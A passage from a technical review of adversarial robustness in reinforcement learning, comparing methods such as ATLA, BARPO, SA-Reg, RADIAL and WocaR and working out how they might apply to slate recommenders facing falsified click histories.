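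Under the assumption, the optimal policy takes the same action whether it sees s or a false version of s, so the attack has no effect and the policy's worst-case return equals its clean return. No other policy can have a higher worst-case return, because that would require a higher clean return than the optimum. This does not contradict the earlier theorem, because in the three-state example the attacker can swap states that need different actions, which the assumption rules out.

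The main dispute is over how often the assumption fails. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove that every state where it fails lies within ε of a tie between optimal actions or of a sudden jump in value that changes the optimal action. They argue that such states are very rare in complex tasks. If values are continuous and ties occur only at finitely many points, the volume of these states is at most proportional to ε^d, where d is the number of state coordinates.

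That estimate looks too favourable for a recommender. If values change continuously and neighbouring groups of users have different best slates, those slates tie all along the boundary between the groups. The exceptions then form a band whose volume shrinks only in proportion to ε. With 32 coordinates, halving ε would divide the first estimate by about 4 billion but would only halve the volume of the band.

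Their evidence also comes from Atari games rather than recommendation. They show frames from Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner in which the attack does not change the right move, and in four Atari games their agents earned about the same reward with and without an attack. A slightly altered frame of Pong still shows where the ball is. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, point out that the game could never produce most of these altered frames, and they use this to clean them up. By contrast, a falsified click history may be identical to another user's real one.

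The assumption cannot hold for every possible history unless all histories of the same length have the same best slate. If an attacker can replace one click, any two histories that differ by one click must have the same best slate, and replacing clicks one at a time can turn any history into any other of the same length. A fairer test would include only histories that real users have. The assumption could then hold if groups with different tastes had histories that differed by many clicks, with no users in between.

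Near-ties make exceptions common even within a group. The action is the whole slate, so replacing even the tenth item changes the action. In Urmian and colleagues' tests, small errors in the scores often caused such a replacement.

These exceptions usually cause only a small loss in long-term value, though. Suppose moving from the true state to the false one changes the long-term value of any slate by at most D. The recommender can then choose a wrong slate only if that slate's true value is within 2D of the best. If this happens at every step, the total loss is at most 2D/(1 − γ), or 10D when γ = 0.8. This bound applies to a recommender that knows the true values and finds the exact best slate. A top-k recommender can lose more, as the clickbait example showed.

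An attack can change many of an agent's actions with little effect on its return. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, attacked an agent that moves around a small continuous map. One standard attack changed the agent's preferred action in 28% of the states it visited, but lowered the average return only from 4.08 to 4.06. An attack that searched for the observation leading to the most harmful action reduced the return to −20.75.

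The conflict is therefore better measured by how much users lose when they get each other's slates than by the share of slates that change. In their later paper on policy optimisation, Li and colleagues describe optimality and robustness as aligned in principle in most practical tasks. For slates, that is plausible when honest and falsified data call for slates that differ only in the last place, but not when an attacker can make a fan of horror films look like a fan of romances. A separate problem is that training can reduce clean return even when optimality and robustness are aligned.

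### Hedging across a slate

A slate can reduce the conflict by including something for each of the possible users. Give the invented platform two slots, and SlateQ's formula gives these values:

| Slate | Value to type 1 | Value to type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x and z | (40 + 12)/(1 + 4 + 2) = 7.43 | 12/(1 + 1 + 2) = 3.00 |
| y and z | 3.00 | 7.43 |
| x and y | 40/(1 + 4 + 1) = 6.67 | 6.67 |

The personalised policy shows each user the item they like together with z. It earns 7.43 on honest data and 3.00 when the attacker swaps the types. Showing x and y to everyone earns 6.67 in both cases. With two slots, full protection therefore reduces the return on honest data by 10%, compared with 50% with one slot.

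The improvement comes from letting the user choose. With one slot, the recommender has to guess the user's type, but with two it can offer both x and y, and users mostly pick the one they like. Offering both also does better than tossing a coin between the two personalised slates, which would earn (7.43 + 3.00)/2 = 5.21.

Sun and Zheng give a general rule for finding the hedge. For each action, the agent finds the action's lowest value across all true states that could have produced the observation. It then chooses the action whose lowest value is highest. With one slot, the rule selects z, and with two it selects x and y.

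The recommender has to apply the rule to whole slates. If it gave each item its worst-case score, x and y would both score 0, because each is worthless to one type, and z would score 2 × 6 = 12. A top-k recommender would show z with either x or y, which guarantees only 3.00. Ranking by the average score across the two types would work in this example, since x and y would score 20 each. In general, though, hedging requires comparing slates across several possible users, which takes more computation than ranking items for one user.

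A hedged slate also helps the recommender learn the user's type. Type 1 users pick x from the slate of x and y four times as often as type 2 users do, so a click on x raises the probability of type 1 from 50% to 80%. Sun and Zheng's agent discards only the states that its history rules out. Under this choice model, either type might click either item, so no click would rule out either type. A recommender would need to update probabilities instead, and could trust the click only if the attacker could not fake it.

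### When hedging fails

Venkatesh and colleagues measured what Sun and Zheng's rule costs when there is no attacker. The results range from nothing to disaster:

| Task | Ordinary agent, clean return | Worst-case rule, clean return |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 500 | 500 |
| Continuous map | 4.08 | 3.67 |
| Grid of 5 × 5 cells | 7.35 | −687 |

On the continuous map, the cautious agent did slightly worse than the ordinary agent on clean data but much better under attack. It earned 1.98 against the attacker that had reduced the ordinary agent to −20.75.

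On the grid, the agent loses a point for every move, gains 10 for reaching the gold and loses 10 for hitting a bomb. The attacker can shift its observed position by one cell. Even on honest data, the agent had to allow for an average of 3.64 possible positions, and no move looked safe in all of them. In 70% of episodes it wandered until the limit of 1,000 steps. When the same agent simply took the action with the highest value, its median return was 7.09, which suggests that its learned values were mostly sound. The caution also helped little in the worst case, where the agent's return was −744, against −969 for the ordinary agent.

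A recommender is unlikely to fail so badly, because a cautious slate still includes something for most users. But the recommendation quality it loses on honest data also depends on how much the users it must allow for differ.

Hedging can also reduce earnings by more than the 10% in the two-slot example, which is only an illustration and has just one item that each type likes. If the platform could leave a slot empty, it would show the liked item alone and earn 8, and hedging would reduce earnings by 17%. If each type liked two items, a personalised slate of both would earn 80/9 = 8.89, and hedging would reduce earnings by 25%.

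With more types to allow for, the cost rises quickly. Suppose the slate has ten slots, each type likes at least ten items of its own, and the appeals and rewards stay the same. A personalised slate then earns 400/41 = 9.76. A hedged slate divides its places equally between the types:

| Types that look alike | Liked items per type | Return of the hedged slate | Clean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 7.69 | 21% |
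| 5 | 2 | 4.71 | 52% |
| 10 | 1 | 2.86 | 71% |

With five types, it would be better to drop the mixture and show ten generally acceptable items like z, if the catalogue has that many. That slate yields 120/21 = 5.71 from every user, a 41% loss on clean data.

Hedging also becomes harder when there are more types than slots. If the two-slot platform gains a third type with its own liked item, the slate of x and y is worth nothing to that type. No fixed slate guarantees more than 3.00, which the personalised policy already guarantees, so a fixed hedge would not help. The recommender could instead show z with one of the three liked items chosen at random. The average return would then be 4.48 for every type, whatever the attacker did, but this is 40% below the personalised policy's clean return of 7.43.

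The clean cost also depends on how strongly the items compete for clicks. In the example with two types and two slots, if the disliked item is clickbait with an appeal of 4 instead of 1, many users click the wrong item. The slate of x and y then earns only 40/9, or about 4.44, and the clean cost rises from 10% to 40%. If the disliked item's appeal were below about 0.38, users would rarely click it, so the slate of x and y would be best for both types even on honest data and there would be no conflict.

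## Why training against the strongest attacker loses clean return

Even when a single policy is best on both honest and falsified data, training may fail to find it. Li and colleagues examine this case in their December 2025 paper on policy optimisation, again assuming that no false state changes the optimal action. Standard training looks for the shared best policy by maximising clean return, while robust training maximises worst-case return. On four simulated robots, robust training ended with 32% to 72% less clean return than standard training.

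### How training gets stuck

Both kinds of training use policy gradients. The policy is a neural network, and the algorithm repeatedly estimates which small change to its weights would raise the return fastest, then makes that change. Eventually it approaches a stationary policy, one that gradient steps no longer improve. That policy may be the best possible, or it may only be better than policies with similar weights.

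Li and colleagues prove that robust training approaches a stationary policy. Over K updates, the average squared gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, down to a floor that depends on how well the algorithm approximates the strongest attacker. The proof assumes smoothness conditions that they acknowledge may not hold for deep networks, and it does not guarantee that the stationary policy performs well. Standard training lacks that guarantee too, but the attacker adds new stationary points where training can get stuck.

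The strongest attacker lowers return slightly for policies that hardly react to false states and sharply for fragile ones. Without an attacker, training can reach the best policy through a series of policies with steadily rising return. If some of those policies are fragile, the attacker makes return fall partway through the series, and training can get stuck before it reaches the best policy.

The paper has a small example with two states and two actions. It leaves them unnamed, but one can read the states as a bored and an engaged user, and the actions as a familiar and a novel slate:

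| Slate | User | Reward | Chance that the user is engaged next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Bored | −0.1 | 1% |
| Familiar | Engaged | 0.5 | 1% |
| Novel | Bored | −0.45 | 30% |
| Novel | Engaged | 0.5 | 80% |

The discount factor is 0.9, half the sessions start with each kind of user, and the attacker can make either kind look like the other. The best policy always shows novel slates and gets a return of 1.03. Always showing familiar slates gets −0.65. Neither policy depends on observations, so the attacker cannot lower either return.

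When standard training starts from the policy that always shows familiar slates, it first learns to show novel slates to engaged users, which has no downside and keeps them engaged. Once the policy does this more than about 78% of the time, engagement lasts long enough that showing novel slates to bored users also becomes worthwhile, and training continues to the best policy.

Robust training cannot start learning to show more novel slates to users who look engaged, because as soon as the policy does so, the attacker makes bored users look engaged and engaged users look bored. Bored users then receive the novel slates, which carry a reward penalty, while engaged users receive familiar ones and lose interest. A policy that shows novel slates only to users who look engaged has a return of 0.22 on clean data but −2.09 under this attack.

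The agent could avoid the swap by showing more novel slates to everyone at once, but its return, calculated from the table, would first fall from −0.65 to about −0.94 and would not recover until about 63% of slates were novel. Return falls at least this low on every gradual path to the best policy, so gradient steps leave the agent where it started. Li and colleagues found that about a third of starting policies in this example ended at a poor stationary policy.

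### The loss on simulated robots

The main experiments use PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, on four simulated walking and running robots, with a budget of ε for each coordinate of the state. Li and colleagues trained 17 agents with each method and reported the median one. They tested it with six attacks, ranging from random noise to attackers trained by reinforcement learning, and the table shows the lowest of the six returns:

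| Task | ε | Clean, standard | Clean, robust | Worst attacked, standard | Worst attacked, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,081 ± 638 | 2,101 ± 588 | 79 ± 2 | 1,001 ± 30 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,662 ± 22 | 2,095 ± 983 | 336 ± 252 | 1,270 ± 502 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 5,048 ± 526 | 1,412 ± 99 | −213 ± 103 | 1,079 ± 48 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,381 ± 1,308 | 1,709 ± 564 | −3,107 ± 1,071 | 1,648 ± 666 |

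The ± figures are standard deviations over 50 episodes of the median agent, so they do not measure variation between training runs.

Ant was the only task where robust training gained more attacked return than it lost in clean return. The robust agent would have a higher average return only if the worst attack hit more than 73% of episodes on Walker2d, 74% on HalfCheetah, 52% on Hopper and 44% on Ant.

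There are good reasons to attribute the loss to the training rather than to a real conflict between clean return and robustness. On Humanoid, a harder task with a two-legged robot, robust training reached a clean return of only 551, against 5,227 for standard training, and it also did worse than standard training under all four attacks that Li and colleagues tried there. A different method in the same paper reached a clean return of 6,177 and at least 5,871 under the same attacks. The robust Hopper agent's higher return under one of the weaker attacks also suggests a training problem, because the false states led it to better actions than it chose from the true ones.

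### Training with a learned attacker

Zhang and colleagues' 2021 paper trains against an attacker that is itself a reinforcement learning agent. The method, ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), repeats two steps:

1. Hold the agent fixed and train the attacker. The attacker observes the true state, chooses a shift within the budget, and receives the agent's reward with the sign reversed.
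2. Hold the attacker fixed and train the agent on the false states.

With the agent fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary MDP, so any standard algorithm can train it, and it needs no access to the agent's weights. Since memory had helped the agent in their grid example, Zhang and colleagues tried ATLA both with a simple network and with an LSTM, a network with memory. The budgets were the same as in the table above, and each cell gives the clean return, then the lowest return under six kinds of attack:

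| Task | Ordinary, no memory | ATLA, no memory | Ordinary, memory | ATLA, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 / 636 | 2,559 / 976 | 3,060 / 784 | 3,487 / 1,224 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 / 1,086 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 3,920 / 3,219 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 / −660 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 5,609 / −886 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
| Ant | 5,687 / −872 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,696 / −513 | 5,612 / 716 |

ATLA reduced clean return by 14% to 30% when the agent had no memory. When the agent had memory, clean return rose on three tasks and fell by 1% on Ant. Some of the gains are uncertain, since the return under attack on HalfCheetah was 2,170 with a standard deviation of 2,097. A penalty for reacting to false states helped most on Ant, where the agent with memory then scored 5,359 without an attack and 3,765 under attack.

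These results complicate the explanation that strong attackers cause the loss. ATLA uses a learned attacker, while Li and colleagues' robust training uses one that follows gradients for a few steps. Learned attackers are usually stronger, but ATLA's loss of clean return was smaller. One possible reason is that ATLA's attacker starts untrained and improves alongside the agent, so the agent may leave the poor region before the attacker becomes strong. Neither paper tests this, and the comparison is rough because their ordinary agents also differ.

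### BARPO: an attacker with a different goal

Li and colleagues' remedy is BARPO (bilevel adversarially robust policy optimisation). It weakens the attacker by changing what it looks for, while leaving its final budget the same. The attacker picks the false state that changes the agent's behaviour most, whether or not the change is harmful. The measure of change is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Each round of training works as follows:

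1. Run the current policy on true states for 2,048 steps and record the rewards.
2. Update a second network that predicts future return, and use it to estimate how much better or worse than average each action turned out to be.
3. For each recorded state, start from the true state and take ten slightly noisy gradient steps towards the false state within the budget that maximises the KL divergence.
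4. Update the policy to make the better actions more likely, both in the true state and in the false one. A weight κ sets how much the false states count.
5. Raise the budget a little for the next round. It grows from zero to its full value over the first three quarters of training, then stays there.

Robust training with a clean-return term follows the same steps, except that step 3 searches for the false state that most lowers the estimated benefit of the recorded action.

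BARPO's attacker cannot do more harm than the strongest attacker with the same budget, so it makes the valleys shallower or leaves them unchanged. In the example with bored and engaged users, BARPO's attacker swaps the two whenever the policy treats them differently. Because the swap never varies, the agent can learn to undo it. It can start showing novel slates to users who look bored but are really engaged, and climb from there to the best policy. On the way, however, it would pass through policies that do very badly on true states, which is a good reason to train on those states as well.

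Li and colleagues also prove that when a gradient-based attack on return changes behaviour slightly, the harm is at least roughly proportional to the KL divergence. This links the two goals but does not show that the false state with the largest KL divergence is nearly the most harmful. The stronger evidence is experimental. The next table separates the effects of the new attacker and of the clean-return term, again with clean return first and worst attacked return second:

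| Task | Strongest attacker + clean term | KL attacker only | KL attacker + clean term (BARPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,699 / 1,130 | 3,675 / 1,037 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,206 / 2,496 | 4,287 / 3,473 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,997 / 1,086 | 3,619 / 3,337 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,388 / 1,185 | 3,647 / 2,659 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Adding the clean-return term restores most of the lost clean return, even with the strongest attacker. The large losses in the earlier table therefore come partly from leaving true states out of the policy update. The KL attacker mainly raises the attacked return. On HalfCheetah, replacing the strongest attacker with the KL attacker nearly triples the worst attacked return, from 1,086 to 3,181, and lowers clean return by 3%.

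Compared with standard training, the full method raised clean return by 20% on Hopper and 2% on Walker2d, but lowered it by 4% on HalfCheetah and 7% on Ant. The loss on Ant depends on κ. With κ = 1, the agent scored 5,024 on clean data and 2,825 under the worst attack. With κ = 0.3, it scored 5,557 and 1,413, both higher than with standard training. An older method that directly penalises changes in behaviour kept slightly more clean return than BARPO on Walker2d and Ant, but its returns under the worst attack were lower, at 997 on Walker2d and 2,355 on Ant.

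BARPO's worst attacked returns are still 34% to 64% below its clean returns, and they vary widely between episodes, with a standard deviation of 1,593 on HalfCheetah. The shared best policy would not have this gap, so either BARPO has not found that policy or the assumption behind it fails at these budgets. BARPO also takes about twice as long to train as ordinary PPO.

Li and colleagues report that training with 10, 15 or 20 attack steps gave similar results, but the "worst" returns in that test appear to exclude the learned attackers. On Ant, for example, the "worst" return for 10 steps is 4,171, which matches BARPO's return under a weaker attack.

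### Attacks that adapt their strength

Schott and colleagues limit how much damage an attack can do to the task itself. Their example is a narrow bridge. If an attacker can blind the agent while it crosses, and there is no other route, the agent has nothing to learn from failing. A "reward-preserving" attack must therefore leave enough return within reach. For each state and action, let Q_clean be the best achievable return without an attack and Q_worst the best achievable under the most damaging one. An attack is allowed only if an agent that has adapted to it could still earn at least

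Q_worst + α(Q_clean − Q_worst)

With Q_clean = 100, Q_worst = 20 and α = 0.6, the attack must leave a return of at least 68 achievable. Setting α to 1 allows no harm, while setting it to 0 allows any attack within the budget.

How cautious the agent becomes also depends on α. When the limits are tight, the agent should give up a point of clean return only if doing so gains more than α/(1 − α) points of worst-case return, which is 1.5 points when α = 0.6.

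The exact rule requires the best policy against every attack, which nobody can compute for a large task. Schott and colleagues instead use a slowly updated copy of the agent and train a network to predict its return under attacks of different sizes. At each step, the method checks 40 sizes and finds the largest that should preserve enough return. It then draws the actual size at random, usually below that limit but occasionally above it to expose the agent to harder attacks.

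They fine-tuned an existing HalfCheetah agent in this way. Agents trained at a fixed attack size did well mainly at that size. Training at random sizes protected against a wider range of sizes, but training with α = 0.6 gave a higher return at every attack size and on clean data. The experiments covered only one task, with three training runs per setting, and did not compare the method with ATLA or BARPO.

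An earlier approach adjusts the attack during training without estimating the return that remains. Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, mix the agent's action a with an attacker's action ā, so the robot carries out (1 − ε)a + εā. The attacker's share, ε, starts at 0.1. By their formula, ε rises when the distance between the two actions is below its recent average and falls when it is above, although they describe the opposite. Either way, the method limits the disturbance by comparing actions and doesn't check whether the task remains solvable.

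In Liu and colleagues' experiments, clean return stayed close to that of standard training on most tasks, while a fixed ε reduced it. The agents also coped better with changes in the robot's mass and friction. The evidence on false states is limited. With the best setting, a Hopper agent earned 3,043 ± 477 on clean data and 2,621 ± 806 under an attack on its observations, but Liu and colleagues give no result for an ordinary agent under the same attack.

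### What carries over to slates

The basic trap seen in robot control could also occur in recommendation, although this is an inference. It only requires that an attacker can exploit the agent's first useful step towards personalisation. The size of the loss on robots is a poor guide to the size of the loss in recommendation.

A robot's motor commands vary continuously, while a top-k slate either stays the same or changes abruptly. BARPO's attacker would get no useful gradient from such a slate, because the KL divergence between two deterministic slate choices is either zero or infinite. A designer could compare item scores or the user's choice probabilities instead. An advantage of choice probabilities is that swapping an unpopular last item would barely change them. An agent that picks a point in a latent space is closer to the robot case. SlateQ does not use policy gradients, so the results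 about stationary policies don't apply to it directly.

Short recommendation sessions should reduce the damage to clean return, though perhaps not by much, because mistakes compound less. A user who sees one poor slate may still like the next, whereas a robot that falls loses the rest of its episode. In the example with bored and engaged users, lowering the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.8 leaves the trap in place but reduces the loss from being stuck in it from about 0.17 to 0.12 per step.

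Simulated robots receive a reward at every step, but a recommender's rewards, such as purchases and return visits, are rare. This makes it hard to estimate which false state does the most long-term harm. Reward-preserving attacks must also predict the return for every attack size, which is even harder. BARPO's attacker chooses false states using only the policy's own probabilities, so sparse rewards would affect its choices less.

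ATLA and reward-preserving training make the agent act on false states and observe the consequences. On a live platform, that would mean deliberately showing people bad slates, so both would need a simulator of users. BARPO is safer because it acts only on true states and computes the false ones afterwards, but it still needs fresh data from each new version of the policy, which an old log cannot supply. The log may also already contain fake clicks. The "true" states in the clean-return term would then be partly false, and training on them would not reliably protect recommendation quality for honest users.

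## Balancing clean and attacked return during training

BARPO's κ, the weight on false states, has a counterpart in most methods that train an agent to withstand attacks. They minimise

ordinary loss + λ · robustness loss

The ordinary loss falls as clean return rises, and λ sets the weight of the robustness loss relative to it. Setting λ = 0 gives standard training. The effect of any other value depends on what the robustness loss measures. Researchers developed the main versions of the robustness loss for control tasks and video games.

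### Three robustness losses

SA-Reg comes from Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper on the state-adversarial MDP. It penalises an agent for behaving differently on a false state than on the true one:

L = E_s [ max D(π(·|s), π(·|s̃)) ], with the maximum over all s̃ in B(s)

E_s is the average over the states the agent visits. D is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of actions. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Implementations usually substitute the KL divergence, which is easier to compute and gives an upper bound on D.

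A designer can estimate the maximum by searching for the worst false state with gradient steps, as BARPO does, or by passing the whole perturbation set through the network to compute a lower and an upper limit for each output. These limits contain every output the set can produce, but they are often too wide, so training may penalize the agent for output changes that no false state in the set could cause.

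Zhang and colleagues compared SA-Reg with a cruder defence, which simply attacked the agent during half of its training steps. Each cell gives the clean return, then the lowest return under five attacks:

| Task | Ordinary training | Attacked half the time | SA-Reg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 / 734 | 174 / 42 | 3,704 / 1,224 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 / 914 | −11 / −12 | 4,487 / 2,076 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 / 884 | 234 / 98 | 6,401 / 4,690 |

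The crude defence ruined the agents. SA-Reg raised both returns on two tasks and cost 3% of clean return on Walker2d.

SA-Reg penalises harmless changes in behaviour as much as harmful ones. RADIAL takes the harm into account. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, start from the advantage of an action, Adv(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), which is how much better it is than the policy's average. For each better-than-average action, RADIAL assumes the lowest probability that any false state could give it. For each worse-than-average action, it assumes the highest. If π_wc stands for these pessimistic probabilities, the loss is essentially

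L = −E_s [ Σₐ π_wc(a|s) · Adv(s,a) ]

RADIAL's version for Q-learning compares the ranges of Q-values that false states could produce for each action. Suppose the chosen action has a Q-value of 10, which false states could lower to 9.4, and another action has a Q-value of 8, which they could raise to 8.7. The ranges do not overlap, but RADIAL also requires a margin between them of half the difference in the original Q-values, here 1. The shortfall is 8.7 − 9.4 + 1 = 0.3, which RADIAL multiplies by the original difference, 2, to get a penalty of 0.6. If the two actions had almost the same Q-value, the penalty would be close to zero, because confusing them would do little harm.

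On the Atari game RoadRunner, an ordinary Q-learning agent scored 43,390 on clean frames and 0 under attack, while a RADIAL agent scored about 44,500 on both. Results were more mixed on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. RADIAL's clean return was 7% to 24% lower than the ordinary agent's on the levels used for training. On the full range of levels, it matched the ordinary agent in two games and was 9% lower in the third. Part of the gap on the training levels may therefore exist because the ordinary agent had memorised them. This is a reason to measure a recommender's clean return on users who were not in the training data.

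WocaR differs from RADIAL in looking further ahead. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, give the example of two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. An agent on that route can react very little to false states and still die from a tiny deviation. The safer choice is the other route, even if both are equally good without an attack. WocaR therefore learns a worst-case value Q_wc for each action, by moving its estimate towards

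r + γ min Q_wc(s′,a′)

where the minimum covers only the actions a′ that an attacker could trigger in the next state. The output limits show which actions those are, so there is no attacker to train. Because the limits are too wide, the estimate tends to be too low. The policy then favours actions with high worst-case values:

L = −E_s [ Σₐ π(a|s) · Q_wc(s,a) ]

RADIAL evaluates attacked actions by their ordinary values, whereas WocaR evaluates the agent's normal actions by their values if attacks continue. Liang and colleagues' full WocaR method also includes a penalty like SA-Reg's, with more weight on states where the choice of action matters most. On Walker2d, its return under the strongest attack was 20% higher than that of the best earlier method, and it used about half the training data.

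### How the losses limit the gap

Andam and colleagues showed in September 2026 that all three losses appear in upper limits on the same quantity, the gap between clean and worst-case return. Their starting point is that an attacked agent is just another policy in the same environment, because rewards and next states still depend on the true state. A theorem by Joshua Achiam and colleagues limits how far the returns of two policies can differ, given how differently they act. Applied to an agent with and without the strongest attack, it gives:

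| Loss | Upper limit on the gap |
|---|---|
| SA-Reg | α · T |
| RADIAL | L_RADIAL / (1 − γ) + α′ · T |
| WocaR | L_WocaR / (1 − γ) + 2α · T |

SA-Reg reduces T, the average total variation distance between the agent's normal and attacked behaviour. The constants are α = 2R/(1 − γ)² and α′ = 2γM/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest possible absolute reward and M is the largest absolute advantage. In the last row, L_WocaR uses worst-case advantages instead of worst-case values, which leaves the gradient unchanged.

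In the RADIAL limit, the first term estimates the harm in states that the agent normally visits, and the second accounts for the attack leading the agent into other states. The second term can still grow if only the first is reduced, which is a good reason to combine RADIAL with SA-Reg.

The WocaR limit is the SA-Reg limit rearranged. By a standard identity, which Andam and colleagues also use, its first term equals minus the gap, so the inequality becomes gap ≤ 2αT − gap. This supports adding SA-Reg to WocaR but does not explain what WocaR contributes.

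The limits are also loose. No return can exceed R/(1 − γ) in size, so the gap cannot exceed 2R/(1 − γ), and the SA-Reg limit improves on that only if T is below 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, this requires normal and attacked behaviour to differ by less than 1% on average. With the γ = 0.8 that Deffayet and colleagues use for slates, the threshold rises to 20%, so the limit is more useful for a recommender with a short horizon.

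For a top-k slate, T would be the share of visited states in which an attacker can change the slate at all, and Urmian and colleagues' tests suggest that this share could be large. SlateQ assumes that only the consumed item affects the reward and the next state, so a better measure is to treat the user's choice as the action and compare choice probabilities. In the earlier example with items a, b, c and d, replacing b with c gives a distance of 0.25, and replacing it with the clickbait item d gives 0.77. Both swaps would count as 1 if the slate were the action.

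On the two-slot platform with items x, y and z, swapping the two user types changes their choices by a distance of 4/7 and lowers the personalised policy's return by 4.43. Sessions last one step, so γ = 0, and the limits on this loss are 11.4 for SA-Reg, 4.43 for RADIAL and 18.4 for WocaR. RADIAL's limit equals the actual loss because there are no later states for the attack to affect.

### From a fixed weight to a constraint

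A designer normally chooses λ by training many agents with different values. Andam and colleagues instead set a floor on worst-case return and adjust λ automatically during training, raising it while the agent's worst-case return is below the floor and lowering it while that return is above.

They cannot measure worst-case return directly, so they use the upper limits on the gap. In two of their methods, RaC-SA and RaC-Radial ("robustness as a constraint"), the designer sets a tolerance η, such as 20%, and the gap may not exceed that share of the current clean return. After each batch of data, the weight becomes

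λ ← max(0, λ + ν(C − Δ))

where C is the estimated upper limit on the gap, Δ is the permitted gap and ν is a small step size. A third method, RaC-Mono, requires only that worst-case return does not fall from one update to the next.

To make this workable, Andam and colleagues estimate the largest reward and advantage from recent data and leave out terms for the change between successive policies. They rescale the gradients of return and robustness to the same length before applying λ, because the large constants would otherwise outweigh the return. They also cap λ. If the loose limit C is always above Δ, λ rises to its cap and the method becomes fixed-weight training again.

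The tests were unusually thorough, with 2,328 attackers for each method on each task. Earlier evaluations used between about 30 and 216. The table compares each constrained method with its closest fixed-λ counterpart, giving clean return and then the lowest return across three families of attack:

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg, fixed λ | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
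| RaC-SA | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
| RADIAL + SA-Reg, fixed λ | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |
| WocaR + SA-Reg, fixed λ | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 / 4,670 | 2,782 / 1,157 | 4,434 / 1,603 |

A constrained method had the highest attacked return on every task, but the advantage is less clear when clean return is also considered. Of the nine comparisons, the constrained method was better on both returns in three, worse on both in two, and better on only one in four. RaC-Radial on Walker2d was the clearest success, with 22% more clean return and 17% more attacked return. On Hopper, all three constrained methods had 9% to 36% less clean return than their counterparts. The table does not include an ordinary agent, so it does not show how much clean return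 is lost in total by training for robustness.

It does support combining losses. Without SA-Reg, RADIAL's lowest attacked return on Walker2d was 543, and WocaR's was 185.

The tolerance did not reliably control the gap. The HalfCheetah agent trained with RaC-SA lost only 4% of its return under the worst attack, although matching the figures with a separate test of different tolerances suggests that its tolerance was 50%. The Hopper agents trained with RaC-SA and RaC-Radial appear to have had a tolerance of 20%, but they lost 53% and 43%. A stricter tolerance did not always help. Under one type of attack, RaC-Radial on HalfCheetah earned 4,680 with a tolerance of 20% but only 888 with 10%. A designer who needs a minimum return under attack would still have to test the finished agent.

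The constrained methods also need tuning, because they replace λ with a tolerance, a step size and a cap. Andam and colleagues searched over all three. For every method, they selected agents by clean return, discarded those that did badly in a short attack test, and reported the best of the rest under the full set of attacks. The figures therefore come from a careful search, and a single training run might do worse. The extra training time was about 20 to 30 minutes on top of two to three hours.

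### A version for SlateQ

None of these methods was designed for slates, but Zhang and colleagues' version of SA-Reg for Q-learning suggests an adaptation. It penalises any false state in which another action overtakes the agent's best one. A top-k recommender could penalise any false state in which an excluded item outscores an included one. This is an untested adaptation, and would work as follows:

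1. Take a user state s from the training data, score each item by f(s,i) = v(s,i) · q(s,i), and find the top-k slate A.
2. Add or replace up to ε clicks in the user's history in many different ways, and compute the false state s̃ that results from each.
3. In each false state, subtract the lowest score in A from the highest score outside it. The result is positive if the false state changes the slate.
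4. Let H(s) be the largest of these differences, or −c if they are all below −c. The constant c is a safety margin, beyond which the recommender gains nothing by separating the items further.
5. Add λ · H(s) to SlateQ's usual squared error for the item values, and update the network.
6. Raise λ if the estimated worst-case return is below the floor, and lower it otherwise.

With one item per slate, H(s) is Zhang and colleagues' penalty with scores in place of Q-values.

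Step 2 is the hardest to do thoroughly. Even two false clicks allow too many possible histories to test, and a partial search might miss the worst one. Computing bounds on the output over a region of embeddings would cover everything in that region, but would also penalise impossible states.

For step 6, the recommender could learn worst-case item values in the style of WocaR. When a user consumes item i, yields reward r and moves to state s′, the estimate q_wc(s,i) would move towards

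r + γ min Σⱼ P(j|s′,Ã) q_wc(s′,j)

with the minimum over all the slates Ã that an attacker could trigger in s′. The only change from SlateQ's own update is that the worst reachable slate replaces the next slate. This would estimate worst-case return directly, without the loose constants. If the search missed some reachable slates, however, the estimate would be too high and λ might fall too soon.

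The penalty should also weight each swap by how much it lowers the value of the whole slate, which SlateQ's formula provides. RADIAL's weighting suggests this approach, but applying it to item scores would misrank the swaps. In the earlier example, b outscores c by 3 and the clickbait item d by only 0.5, so score differences would give the swap with c six times the weight of the swap with d. Yet replacing b with c lowers the slate's value by only 0.75, while replacing it with d lowers it by 2.46.

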